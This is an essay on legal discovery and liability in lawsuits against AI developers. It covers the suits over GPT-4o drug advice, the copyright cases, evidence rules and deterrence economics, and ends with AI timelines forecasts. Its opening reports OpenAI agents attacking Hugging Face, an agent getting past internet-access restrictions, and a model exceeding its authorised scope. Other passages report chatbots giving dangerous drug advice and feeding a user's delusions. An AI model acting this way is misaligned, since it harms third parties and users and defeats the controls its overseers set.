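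OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence against assuming that a company will keep behaving as it once did. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' account of a Wall Street Journal report. Someone who knew only the families' version of GPT-4o's launch would not have expected such restraint from a company under heavy competition.

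The circumstances were also different. In 2024 the danger was still a matter of judgement inside the company, but by September 2026 outsiders knew about the Hugging Face attack and a US senator was investigating. The same executives may have acted differently only because ignoring the problem had become riskier. In that case the old documents would still help to predict how they would respond to a danger nobody outside had noticed. Internal records of the pauses could show whether OpenAI's safety staff could stop the training themselves or had to persuade Altman to do it.

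## Whether a suit over a retired model can reach its successors

Sam Nelson's parents are suing over GPT-4o, which is no longer available in ChatGPT. If their lawyers ask how GPT-5 answers questions about mixing drugs, OpenAI can object that Nelson died two months before GPT-5 came out. American law has no general rule that either limits discovery to the product that did the harm or guarantees access to its successors. The judge decides, based mainly on what the plaintiffs have to prove and how much work the request would cause.

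### Relevance, burden and other model years

Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party obtain any unprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Courts judge proportionality by weighing the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. A document can meet this test even if it would be inadmissible at trial. In an order in Kadrey v. Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that plaintiffs need not prove their case to get discovery, but must show that the request is a "worthwhile endeavor" given these factors.

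California's somewhat broader discovery rules govern the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Section 2017.010 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows discovery of anything relevant to the subject matter of the case that is admissible or seems likely to lead to admissible evidence. Section 2017.020 requires the judge to limit discovery if its burden clearly outweighs the likelihood of finding such evidence. A state judge therefore has a little more room to allow questions about later models.

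Courts have already faced this problem with cars and aircraft. Someone injured in one year's model asks for the crash tests of another, and the manufacturer objects that it is a different product. Courts usually ask whether the two are "substantially similar" in the respects relevant to the case. In Fine v. Facet Aerospace Products (1990), a federal court in New York held that other models are relevant if they share the characteristics at issue in the lawsuit. A new engine, for example, would not matter in a dispute about brakes. Judges tend to apply the test more strictly when deciding what a jury may hear than when deciding what a manufacturer must disclose.

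GPT-4o and GPT-5 have different weights, the numbers a model learns in training that largely determine its answers, so a judge could reasonably treat their test scores as facts about two separate products. But the models may have shared a written policy on drug questions, a training method that rewards answers users like, or a classifier (a separate program that screens messages for danger). Lawyers have a better argument for requesting information about a shared component than for requesting everything about GPT-5.

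A claim for punitive damages can give lawyers a reason to ask who had the authority to overrule a safety team, which is not a characteristic of the product. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, or knowingly approved, malicious, oppressive or fraudulent conduct. A plaintiff therefore has to find out which executives knew of a danger and what they did about it. In Hilliard v. A. H. Robins (1983), a case over the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, a California appeals court held that a company's later conduct can bear on this question. A family could use that ruling to ask how the same executives treated similar warnings about a newer model.

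### Models that appear during the case

A company may answer the plaintiffs' questions in March and release another model in June. Rule 26(e) requires it to correct or complete an earlier answer once it learns that the answer is materially wrong or incomplete. If OpenAI had listed every model that used a certain filter, it might have to add the new one. But the rule does not widen the original question, so if the plaintiffs had asked only about GPT-4o, OpenAI would not have to add information about GPT-5.

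In California, plaintiffs generally have to ask again to get information that the defendant acquires after its first responses. Sections 2030.070 and 2031.050 let them do so twice before the court first sets a trial date and once afterwards. A law firm that forgets to ask may never learn about the newer model.

Rule 15(d) lets a federal judge accept a supplemental pleading about events after the complaint, and section 464 of California's code lets a state judge do the same. Nelson's parents could, for example, ask to add an allegation that a newer model still gives the same dangerous advice. The judge can refuse if the request comes too late or would be unfair to OpenAI.

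Even a pending request to change the claims can affect discovery. In Concord v. Anthropic, music publishers sought to amend their complaint, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) said the pending request necessarily affected the scope of discovery, even under discovery requests the publishers had already made. The court ordered Anthropic to produce its unredacted briefs from the Bartz case and data from two pirate libraries, and to supplement an earlier sworn answer.

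### A safeguard that came after the harm

Nelson died in May 2025. Suppose that in September OpenAI gave a newer model a filter that stops it from recommending Xanax to someone who has taken kratom. Nelson's parents would like to tell the jury that OpenAI's decision to add the filter proves GPT-4o was unsafe without it.

If a company takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars the plaintiff from using that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, companies might delay repairs for fear that the repairs would be used against them at trial.

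Rule 407 restricts what a jury may hear, but lawyers can still ask what the filter cost, how well it worked and when somebody first proposed it. If an engineer had suggested it in January 2025 and a manager had said no, Rule 407 would not exclude that exchange, because it took place before the death. The jury may also hear about the filter itself if OpenAI disputes that it was feasible, or if a witness claims that nothing more could have been done. OpenAI could avoid the first by admitting that the filter was feasible. Many federal courts also let juries see the internal investigation that led to a repair, which they treat as separate from the repair itself.

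California law is more favorable to plaintiffs in strict liability cases. Section 1151 of the state's Evidence Code bars evidence of later remedial measures as proof of negligence, but in Ault v. International Harvester (1974) the state's supreme court held that the section does not apply to strict product liability. The manufacturer had replaced an aluminium gearbox housing with an iron one after the plaintiff's accident. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a repair from one jury.

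OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is a service may therefore also affect what the families can use as evidence. If they keep their strict liability claims, they can argue under Ault that the new filter shows GPT-4o was defective, but section 1151 would bar that argument if only negligence claims remain. The Soelberg estate and the Tumbler Ridge families are in federal court, where the similar bar in Rule 407 applies to both kinds of claim.

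The date of the injury also affects whether a safeguard can be used as evidence. Bowen Wan asked about lamotrigine in January 2026. If OpenAI had added a comparable filter for prescription drugs to GPT-5 in September 2025, the filter would have existed for four months by then. Neither Rule 407 nor section 1151 excludes a measure that the company took before the injury. Her parents could tell the jury that OpenAI had a safer model and kept offering the other one. The filter might be central to a suit over a death in February 2026, even if it were inadmissible in a federal suit over a death in May 2025.

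Rule 407 can also limit what the public learns. If it keeps a test report out of the trial, the plaintiffs' lawyers may be the only outsiders who ever read it.

### What judges ordered in the copyright cases

Copyright suits have produced the clearest rulings on later AI models. A successor model is relevant to such a suit if its developer trained it on the same books or songs, which is easier to show than a dangerous behavior shared by two chatbots.

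The plaintiffs in Kadrey wanted Meta's answers to cover Llama 5, a model that was still far from release. Meta said that questions about it were hypothetical. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson agreed with the plaintiffs. His *Discovery Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) forbade Meta to withhold otherwise relevant documents just because they concerned Llama 5. He gave almost no reasons, perhaps because Meta said it was not withholding any such documents. But requests about future models still had to be relevant to the case. He denied one about Meta's decision not to release its newest models in the European Union because it had little to do with copyright, though a regulator might want to read about that decision.

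Two weeks later Hixson refused to make Meta search the email of everyone who worked on AI, at least a thousand people, instead of the agreed 15. The plaintiffs had asked for this nine days before fact discovery closed. He also declined to add a year and a half to the period the documents covered, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 351* (2025). That second refusal makes the ruling on Llama 5 less useful, because most of a future model's history comes after an early cut-off date.

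In Concord, Anthropic objected that the publishers' definition of Claude, its family of models, included irrelevant technology. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen wrote a three-part definition in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Resolving Discovery Dispute* (2024). It covered the released models from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earlier models that Anthropic had trained on the publishers' lyrics and used to train Claude, and similar models that it was using to train unreleased versions. She told the parties to negotiate an end date. She called Anthropic's warning of an immense burden premature because the company had not yet assessed the individual requests.

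In December 2024, the authors asked OpenAI for documents about models in development, and they got part of what they wanted. At the hearing, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman said such discovery seemed reasonable but told them to narrow their requests. When the parties failed to agree, he adopted OpenAI's compromise. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Discovery Motions* (2025) required OpenAI to include unfinished GPT models in its searches for copyright complaints, efforts to stop models repeating their training text, and deals with third parties. OpenAI also had to let the authors inspect the training text of any such model that had finished its first stage of training and was meant for release, including one code-named Orion.

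OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 about six weeks after that order, so the authors' lawyers were entitled to inspect the training text of a frontier model before the public could use it. This is strong evidence that discovery is not limited to old models. But the order did not give the public access to that text, and it did not cover safety tests.

The New York court, by contrast, excluded newer models. When Judge Sidney Stein combined the authors' class actions, he limited them to seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o Mini. Six were on a list that OpenAI had supplied in response to the Authors Guild and that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had adopted in a discovery ruling. The authors' new complaint nevertheless included GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and all "successors". Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025) of 27 October struck these out because they exceeded his earlier instructions, but it did not hold that the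 newer models were irrelevant.

Stein gave fuller reasons in a suit by Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and IGN. It had sued over nine models that were not yet part of the combined proceeding, among them o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. His *Opinion & Order* (2025) of 15 December, issued four months after GPT-5 came out, paused the case for all nine. He wrote that investigating them would require more documents and witnesses, and that the delay would harm the public's interest in a quick answer to the main copyright questions.

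Wang has meanwhile given the plaintiffs broad access to the material that remains. In March 2026 she told OpenAI to produce two more collections of chat logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, after removing details that could identify users. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) also quotes her finding that the witness OpenAI chose to testify for it was not properly prepared.

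The California judges were ruling on requests in single lawsuits, while Stein was trying to keep many lawsuits moving together. Ethan Schulman, the judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, is in a position more like Stein's, and he too might put newer models aside to save time. That would be harder if a case such as the Habibs' concerns a newer model from the start. Discovery about that model would then be part of the proceeding, and the families suing over GPT-4o would not have to prove that the two models are similar.

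### Asking a court to change the current product

Nelson's parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, are seeking damages and have asked the court to pause ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January 2026. It lets people upload their medical records and receive personalised health advice. CNA reported that it still had a waiting list in May.

Unlike damages, which compensate for past harm, an injunction controls what a company does next, so a judge deciding whether to grant one needs to know about the product people are using now. California judges normally refuse an injunction if the harmful conduct has stopped and is unlikely to happen again, so the withdrawal of GPT-4o gives OpenAI a real defence. But to rely on it, the company would have to show that its current products are different, and the parents' lawyers could ask for the tests behind that claim.

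Both sides in a lawsuit over an overdose death have already made such claims in public. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT's current safeguards are designed to identify distress and handle harmful requests safely. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the parents' lawyers replied in effect that a new model is not enough, because "nothing has shifted in OpenAI's business practices". Test results for ChatGPT Health and records of who approved its launch would help a judge decide between these claims.

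The request has weaknesses. Nelson died about seven months before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, so he never used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the parents rely partly on California's Unfair Competition Law. A private person can sue under that law only after losing money or property, and OpenAI may argue that ChatGPT Health caused the parents no such loss. If the judge strikes out the request early, the parents will lose their easiest route to documents about the current product.

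Someone who is still at risk has a better claim. The woman who says ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions asked the court to stop it from providing therapy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* quotes her warning, in the complaint, that the danger to her will grow when he regains access. Her case is about GPT-4o, but the danger she describes would come from whichever model he used next. In July 2026, a former pastor named Winters, who blames ChatGPT for a medical crisis, also asked for ChatGPT Health to be suspended until independent evaluators had reviewed it. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI again answered that newer versions do better.

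A request for an injunction can also end without producing any evidence. The music publishers in Concord sought one early in their case, and Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails on its current models, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). After that agreement, the judge no longer had to examine how well the guardrails worked.

### The old model as evidence

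A transcript shows what GPT-4o told Nelson once. Chance affects a chatbot's answers, so an expert would have to run the conversation many times to learn how often it would give the same advice. The expert could then add the newer filter and see whether the advice stopped, which would be good evidence that a safer design was possible. Reading the software could not settle either question. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that nobody knows precisely why a model makes the choices it does.

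Federal Rule 34 and section 2031.010 of California's code allow parties to test electronic material as well as read it. But to recreate the ChatGPT that Nelson used, the expert would need more than the weights. The test would also require the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to the model), the classifiers, the settings that control randomness and any routing rules that decide which model answers a message. The expert would also need Nelson's saved data, because his parents say ChatGPT remembered details of his drug use and tailored its advice accordingly. GPT-4o changed several times under one name, so the expert would need dated logs to identify the right version. If any part were missing, OpenAI could object that the expert had tested a different system.

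A company has to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Under federal Rule 37(e), a judge can remedy the loss of electronic evidence if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and the evidence cannot be replaced. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. California courts also penalise companies that destroy evidence once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable.

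OpenAI already faced a dozen injury suits when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so it must have known that evidence about the model mattered. It is less clear that OpenAI has to maintain a complete working copy, since the law requires only reasonable steps to preserve evidence, and keeping an old system in working order is expensive even though storing its files is cheap. The duty to preserve evidence may also have begun too late to cover some versions that OpenAI replaced before the Raines sued.

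The copyright cases show why timing matters. OpenAI deleted two collections of books in 2022, a year before anyone sued it over copyright. According to Legal Reader, these are the only training datasets the company says it has deleted. The authors suing OpenAI have had to argue about why it deleted the books instead of examining them. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion. She thought the messages could help show wilful infringement (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025)).

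A court can order a company to keep evidence long before it decides who may see it. In May 2025 the New York court ordered OpenAI to save chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) describes. These included conversations that users had chosen to erase. In October the court let the company largely return to its usual practice. An order to keep one retired model would raise fewer privacy problems, as long as it did not cover everyone's chats.

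Some developers have preserved old models for other reasons. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. It cited research, users' attachment to particular models and the models' possible interests. The promise does not cover all the surrounding software. Meta published the weights of its main Llama models, so outsiders have copies it cannot withdraw. OpenAI does not appear to have made a comparable promise about GPT-4o.

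Nelson's parents want the court to order the permanent destruction of GPT-4o. If the court agreed before the other families' cases ended, those families could lose the chance to test the model. The court could avoid this by postponing the destruction, or by having OpenAI keep one copy that only experts in the lawsuits may use.

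## Whether companies act before any document appears

Managers who expect a lawsuit may test a model more thoroughly today, even if no outsider reads the results for years. Sharkey relies partly on this effect. If it is strong, late disclosure matters less.

Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this reasoning to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks people should mainly sue the models' developers for negligence, although many scholars prefer strict liability, under which care is no defence. Under negligence, a company's lawyers can make a better argument for caution, because they can tell the chief executive that following or exceeding best practice in testing will offer some protection in court.

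Ramakrishnan also cites research which found that reputational harm from a lawsuit deters a company more than the money it may have to pay. That harm can start with the complaint, long before any judgment. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that even slow courts may encourage care, because companies dread years of litigation. But they gave lawsuits only a supporting role, and would choose regulation if they could have only one of the two. A final judgment can take years or even decades, and most cases settle first, so developers get few rulings on what reasonable care requires.

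Chatbot companies have changed their products before the injury suits made any internal documents public. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters that November. But both companies acted after deaths and lawsuits, while regulators and reporters were watching, so their changes are weak evidence that the prospect of a distant lawsuit makes a company careful before anyone is harmed. If the families are right that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week, the prospect of lawsuits mattered less to it than launching before Google.

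### What a later lawsuit costs today

A company that discounts future costs will give less weight to damages the longer it expects to wait before paying them:

discounted cost = p × D / (1 + r)^t

Here p is the chance of liability, D the damages, r the company's discount rate (roughly the yearly return it could earn on the money elsewhere) and t the delay in years. With a five-year delay, 62% of the deterrent remains at a 10% discount rate and 27% at a 30% rate.

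One of Ramakrishnan's hypothetical examples shows how this affects a safety decision. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in harm. Basic precautions cost $10 million and cut the chance to 1%, advanced ones cost $50 million and cut it to 0.5%, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and cut it to 0.1%. The table shows the cost of precautions plus the expected liability, on the assumption that a liable company loses all its assets and that a jury would excuse a company with at least advanced precautions.

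| Precautions | Judgment at once | Five years later, 10% rate | Five years later, 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | $62m | $27m |
| Basic | $60m | $41m | $23m |
| Advanced, strict liability | $75m | $66m | $57m |
| Advanced, negligence | $50m | $50m | $50m |
| Comprehensive, negligence | $200m | $200m | $200m |

If the judgment came immediately, a negligence rule would make advanced precautions the cheapest choice for the company. With a five-year delay, basic precautions would be cheaper for the company, even though the advanced ones would prevent another $1 billion of expected harm for $40 million. At a 10% discount rate, the company no longer has a financial reason to choose advanced precautions once the delay reaches about two years and four months, which is less than the median wait for a federal civil trial. At a 30% rate, that happens at about ten months.

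In Ramakrishnan's example, basic precautions leave the company with $50 million of expected liability, so it would not spend another $190 million on comprehensive precautions to avoid that liability, even if the jury demanded them. His figures therefore don't support his claim that a negligence rule gives the company a significant incentive to adopt even the comprehensive precautions. The calculation leaves out reputation, which could change the result. Interest on damages can also offset some of the discounting. California adds 10% a year in some personal injury cases if the defendant rejected a settlement offer and the jury then awards more than the offer.

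A company that may not survive until the judgment has less reason to worry about it. If its discount rate is 10% and it has a 15% chance each year of failing with nothing left to pay, only 28% of the deterrent remains after five years, about the same as at a 30% discount rate with no risk of failure.

A race for market position has a similar effect. If managers believe the first company to launch will keep most of the customers, another month of testing may cost them far more than damages they might pay in five years. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an "existential" race for market share among frontier developers and adds that their founders tend to be overconfident. Google and Meta are in the same race, even though they can reasonably expect to exist in five years.

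### Where damages are a poor deterrent

Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, any further harm costs the company nothing. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. One disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would take everything the developer has, so it would choose whichever release earned more. A negligence rule is somewhat better, because the developer might avoid liability by showing that it had been careful.

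Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* suggests that a court could award punitive damages after a smaller accident that the company survived, to make it take the larger danger seriously. But Ramakrishnan warns that a developer already facing ruin might take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive the judgment, which he calls a gamble for resurrection. A slow court would give the developer more time to take those risks.

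The problem for individual deaths may be that damages are too small. If each of the 33 coordinated ChatGPT cases cost OpenAI the $6 million that the Los Angeles jury awarded KGM, the total would be about $200 million, or 0.02% of the company's $852 billion valuation. Punitive damages could raise this considerably.

Insurance could make companies pay now for liability they might not face for years, if insurers charged careless developers more. But many insurers are now avoiding the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, thinks insurers could make frontier developers safer if the law required cover for catastrophes and encouraged a specialised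 insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, are more doubtful because of what happened with cyber insurance.

Some victims never find out whom to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a woman whose bank login is stolen by a criminal using an AI system. She may not know AI was involved, let alone which model. Ramakrishnan points out that this can reward developers for publishing a model's weights, which is the riskier kind of release. A developer that offers a model through an API can log what users do with it, while one that publishes the weights has no such logs for a victim's lawyer to request. Other harms, such as election interference, may not injure anyone in a way courts recognise. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no plaintiffs left, or no working courts.

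The managers who took the risk may also leave with their bonuses before the company pays. Ramakrishnan suggests making directors and officers personally liable for some catastrophes if their company had not hired independent investigators. Even managers who stay will act on their own estimate of p, which may be too low. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to release models will be those that most underestimate the danger.

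### Reasons to write less down

Fear of lawsuits can discourage safety research, which is the most troubling point Ramakrishnan makes about his own proposal. A test that reveals a danger may help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm and that managers knew of the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. A company that never runs the test avoids creating that evidence. Makers of toxic chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can often require them to test. With frontier AI, the public relies heavily on developers to discover the risks.

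The best evidence that companies behave this way comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on interviews with lawyers and specialists in security, risk and insurance, reports that lawyers often run the response to a cyberattack, partly because they may be able to keep the findings confidential. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes the study's finding that lawyers explicitly tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities, for example with red markings.

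After the bank Capital One lost the personal data of 100 million customers in 2019, a judge ordered it to give the plaintiffs its investigators' report. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), some lawyers responded to the ruling by doing more to limit written reports and recommendations after breaches, which made it harder for companies to learn from those breaches. Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes a law firm's advice to consider having no investigative reports.

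Sending the work through lawyers does not reliably keep it secret. Baker McKenzie's *Protecting Privilege Over Forensic Incident Reports in Data Breach Cases* (2021) describes another case in which a company had to disclose such reports, because the judge found that the company would have created them in the ordinary course of business. Rulings like this help plaintiffs, but companies may also conclude from them that writing nothing is safer.

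The interviews show that some lawyers do this, but not how often. They also mostly concern investigations after an attack, whereas an AI developer has to test a model before release to know whether it works. Two frontier developers have nevertheless behaved in similar ways. In a 2024 antitrust ruling, Judge Amit Mehta criticised Google for training employees to avoid certain words, encouraging them to copy lawyers into sensitive emails and letting internal chats auto-delete after 24 hours. In October 2025 a judge in the District of Columbia found that Meta's lawyers, to limit liability, had advised researchers to remove or block parts of their work on harm to teenagers. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings.

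Companies also avoid bad news for reasons other than fear of lawsuits. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found Japan's nuclear industry engaged in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts before the Fukushima disaster. An AI developer might likewise avoid a test because a worrying result could delay a launch.

Managers can avoid writing down an argument more easily than they can avoid testing a model. A developer needs test scores to improve its product, but a chief executive can overrule a safety researcher in a conversation that nobody records. Written records of such arguments last longest as evidence, but they may also be the easiest to keep out of a company's files.

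### When records help the defendant

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies on its testing of GPT-4o. In its November 2025 answer, the company said it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including on mental health, and that the model had passed. Ramakrishnan looked for a developer that had answered such a lawsuit by saying nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behaviour, and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions, which is hard to prove without records.

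Kierans and colleagues argue that the savings from good records can cover the cost of keeping them. They cite a study of nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thoroughly documenting how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to obtain. Makers of aviation software document their work closely, but regulators require it, so their example does not show what they would do voluntarily.

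The same records can also help plaintiffs. In *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, defence lawyers Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) describe how plaintiffs use internal design discussions and test data at trial to tell jurors that the company knew people would trust its product and "chose speed to market over safety". A company's lawyers may therefore want it to keep a full record of the tests a model passed but write down very little about staff who wanted more time. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without becoming safer.

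Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require developers to investigate and document risks, and let them use those records as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages for developers that fail to look for or disclose the harm they cause, but he doubts changes to liability will be enough. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was a better way to govern AI. He has since changed his mind because dangerous capabilities are now emerging. He wants the law to require developers to investigate risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

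### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks lawsuits could do more harm than good. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argues that software has driven American growth partly because developers are hard to sue and disclaim liability in their contracts, and that heavy liability could stop software from driving growth. He compares lawsuits to a casino, in which a lucky few receive large sums. He also doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, since managers tend to ignore costs that extreme.

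Ball doesn't defend the status quo, which he thinks the courts may overturn anyway. One of his alternatives would protect developers that meet agreed safety standards. Another would have AI systems negotiate contracts between developers and business customers, setting out who pays if something goes wrong. Participating developers would be immune from tort claims. The contracts could provide for injured bystanders, but Ball accepts that they probably could not cover catastrophes.

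The best answer is in a reader's comment under the essay. A bystander has no contract with the developer and no obligation to accept one. If a careless developer does not pay for the harm, the bystander bears the loss, although the developer could have prevented it far more easily. Suzanne Adams, for example, never agreed to the risks of her son's conversations with ChatGPT. In an argument published by the Institute for Law & AI, a supporter of liability similarly points out that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of AI while other people bear most of the risk.

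This answer is less persuasive for a business that chose to use an AI system and could negotiate the terms. It also doesn't address Ball's concern about innovation. Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law lets courts consider how a model benefits other people and dismiss weak claims early, though he admits judges may get the balance wrong.

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree more about catastrophic risks, and neither expects lawsuits to control them. In 2025 they co-wrote an article arguing that one of the main tasks of frontier AI regulation is to help policymakers and the public understand how serious those risks are.

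## How soon disclosure would have to come to matter for frontier AI risk

No single deadline for disclosure suits every decision, because officials make some decisions faster than others. Documents about a dangerous chatbot may come too late to protect its users but early enough to inform a legislature that is writing a law on safety tests.

A document can affect a decision only if the disclosure lag and the response lag together end before it is too late to act:

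disclosure lag + response lag < time available

A disclosed fact must still be true when officials act on it. Suppose a model will stay in use for four months after a harm, and a regulator needs two weeks to issue an order. The regulator would have to read the documents within three and a half months of the harm. In practice the documents would have to come much sooner, because an order issued just before the model goes out of use would protect almost nobody.

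### Four decisions and the time each allows

Officials who want to restrict a model that people are already using have days or weeks. They need to know what the model does, how often, and how many people it could hurt. They can get this from test results and usage logs, which go out of date quickly but only have to stay accurate for a few weeks. An authority that already has the power to act can respond quickly. In March 2023, eleven days after a leak of ChatGPT users' details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the EU. Ordinary discovery is too slow for such decisions, since even the quickest families took about four months to sue.

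A regulator that wants to set conditions on a developer's next release has only weeks or months to do so. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 fourteen weeks after GPT-5. A regulator that needed six weeks to study the evidence and negotiate conditions would have had to get the evidence within eight weeks of GPT-5's launch. The useful facts would have been which faults OpenAI had not fixed, whether its monitoring would catch them next time and who could stop the release. Most of these facts would easily stay true for eight weeks, but lawsuits rarely bring them out that soon. Even New Mexico, whose case against Meta was already in discovery, took about eight months to make a chatbot test public. Most of the people who have such facts in time work for the developer.

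Legislators usually have one or two sessions to write rules on testing and audits. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect less than a year later, on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, will have taken about 22 months when it comes into force in January 2027. If legislators want to act within two years of a harm and need nine months to pass a bill, they must have the documents disclosed in a lawsuit within about 15 months of the harm. A lawsuit as fast as Bartz could meet that deadline if the plaintiffs sued within five months of the harm, but one as slow as Kadrey could not.

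Legislators need to know whether companies follow their own testing plans and what managers do when a test goes badly. Under the half-lives assumed earlier for illustration, a written safeguard has a 40% chance of still applying after two years, compared with 76% for a fact about who can overrule a release.

People who design liability and oversight institutions may be able to wait years for disclosure. They need to know how companies respond to warnings when financial and competitive pressures favor ignoring them, and whether insurers can cover the damage. These facts can stay relevant after many models have been replaced. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, in September 1957, about three months before the first large commercial reactor in the United States started up. Kierans and colleagues conclude from nuclear power that people should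 discuss liability once a risk is visible, before the harm happens. They also note that the act's cap on liability does not limit the damage an accident can do. Congress has amended the act several times, so evidence that comes out after an institution exists can still improve it.

### From a July 2026 incident to a rule in April 2031

Suppose an AI system causes harm in July 2026. Internal documents become public 33 months later, in April 2029, and a binding rule follows 24 months after that, in April 2031. Both lags are assumptions. The first is close to the median wait for a federal civil trial, and the second is slightly longer than New York will have needed for the RAISE Act. With the same half-lives, a test result would have about a 1 in 700 chance of still applying by April 2031, a written safeguard would have an 11% chance, and a fact about who can overrule a release would have a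 52% chance.

Whether April 2031 is too late depends on how fast AI improves. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

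In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They compared real progress with AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario. The project calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Halstead was more cautious and put the chance of its arrival at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His estimates leave roughly one chance in three that a rule made in April 2031 would come before the automated coder.

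The group sharply shortened its forecasts in November. METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI systems, concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Once it arrived, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, the April 2031 rule would come more than three years after the milestone it was supposed to prepare for.

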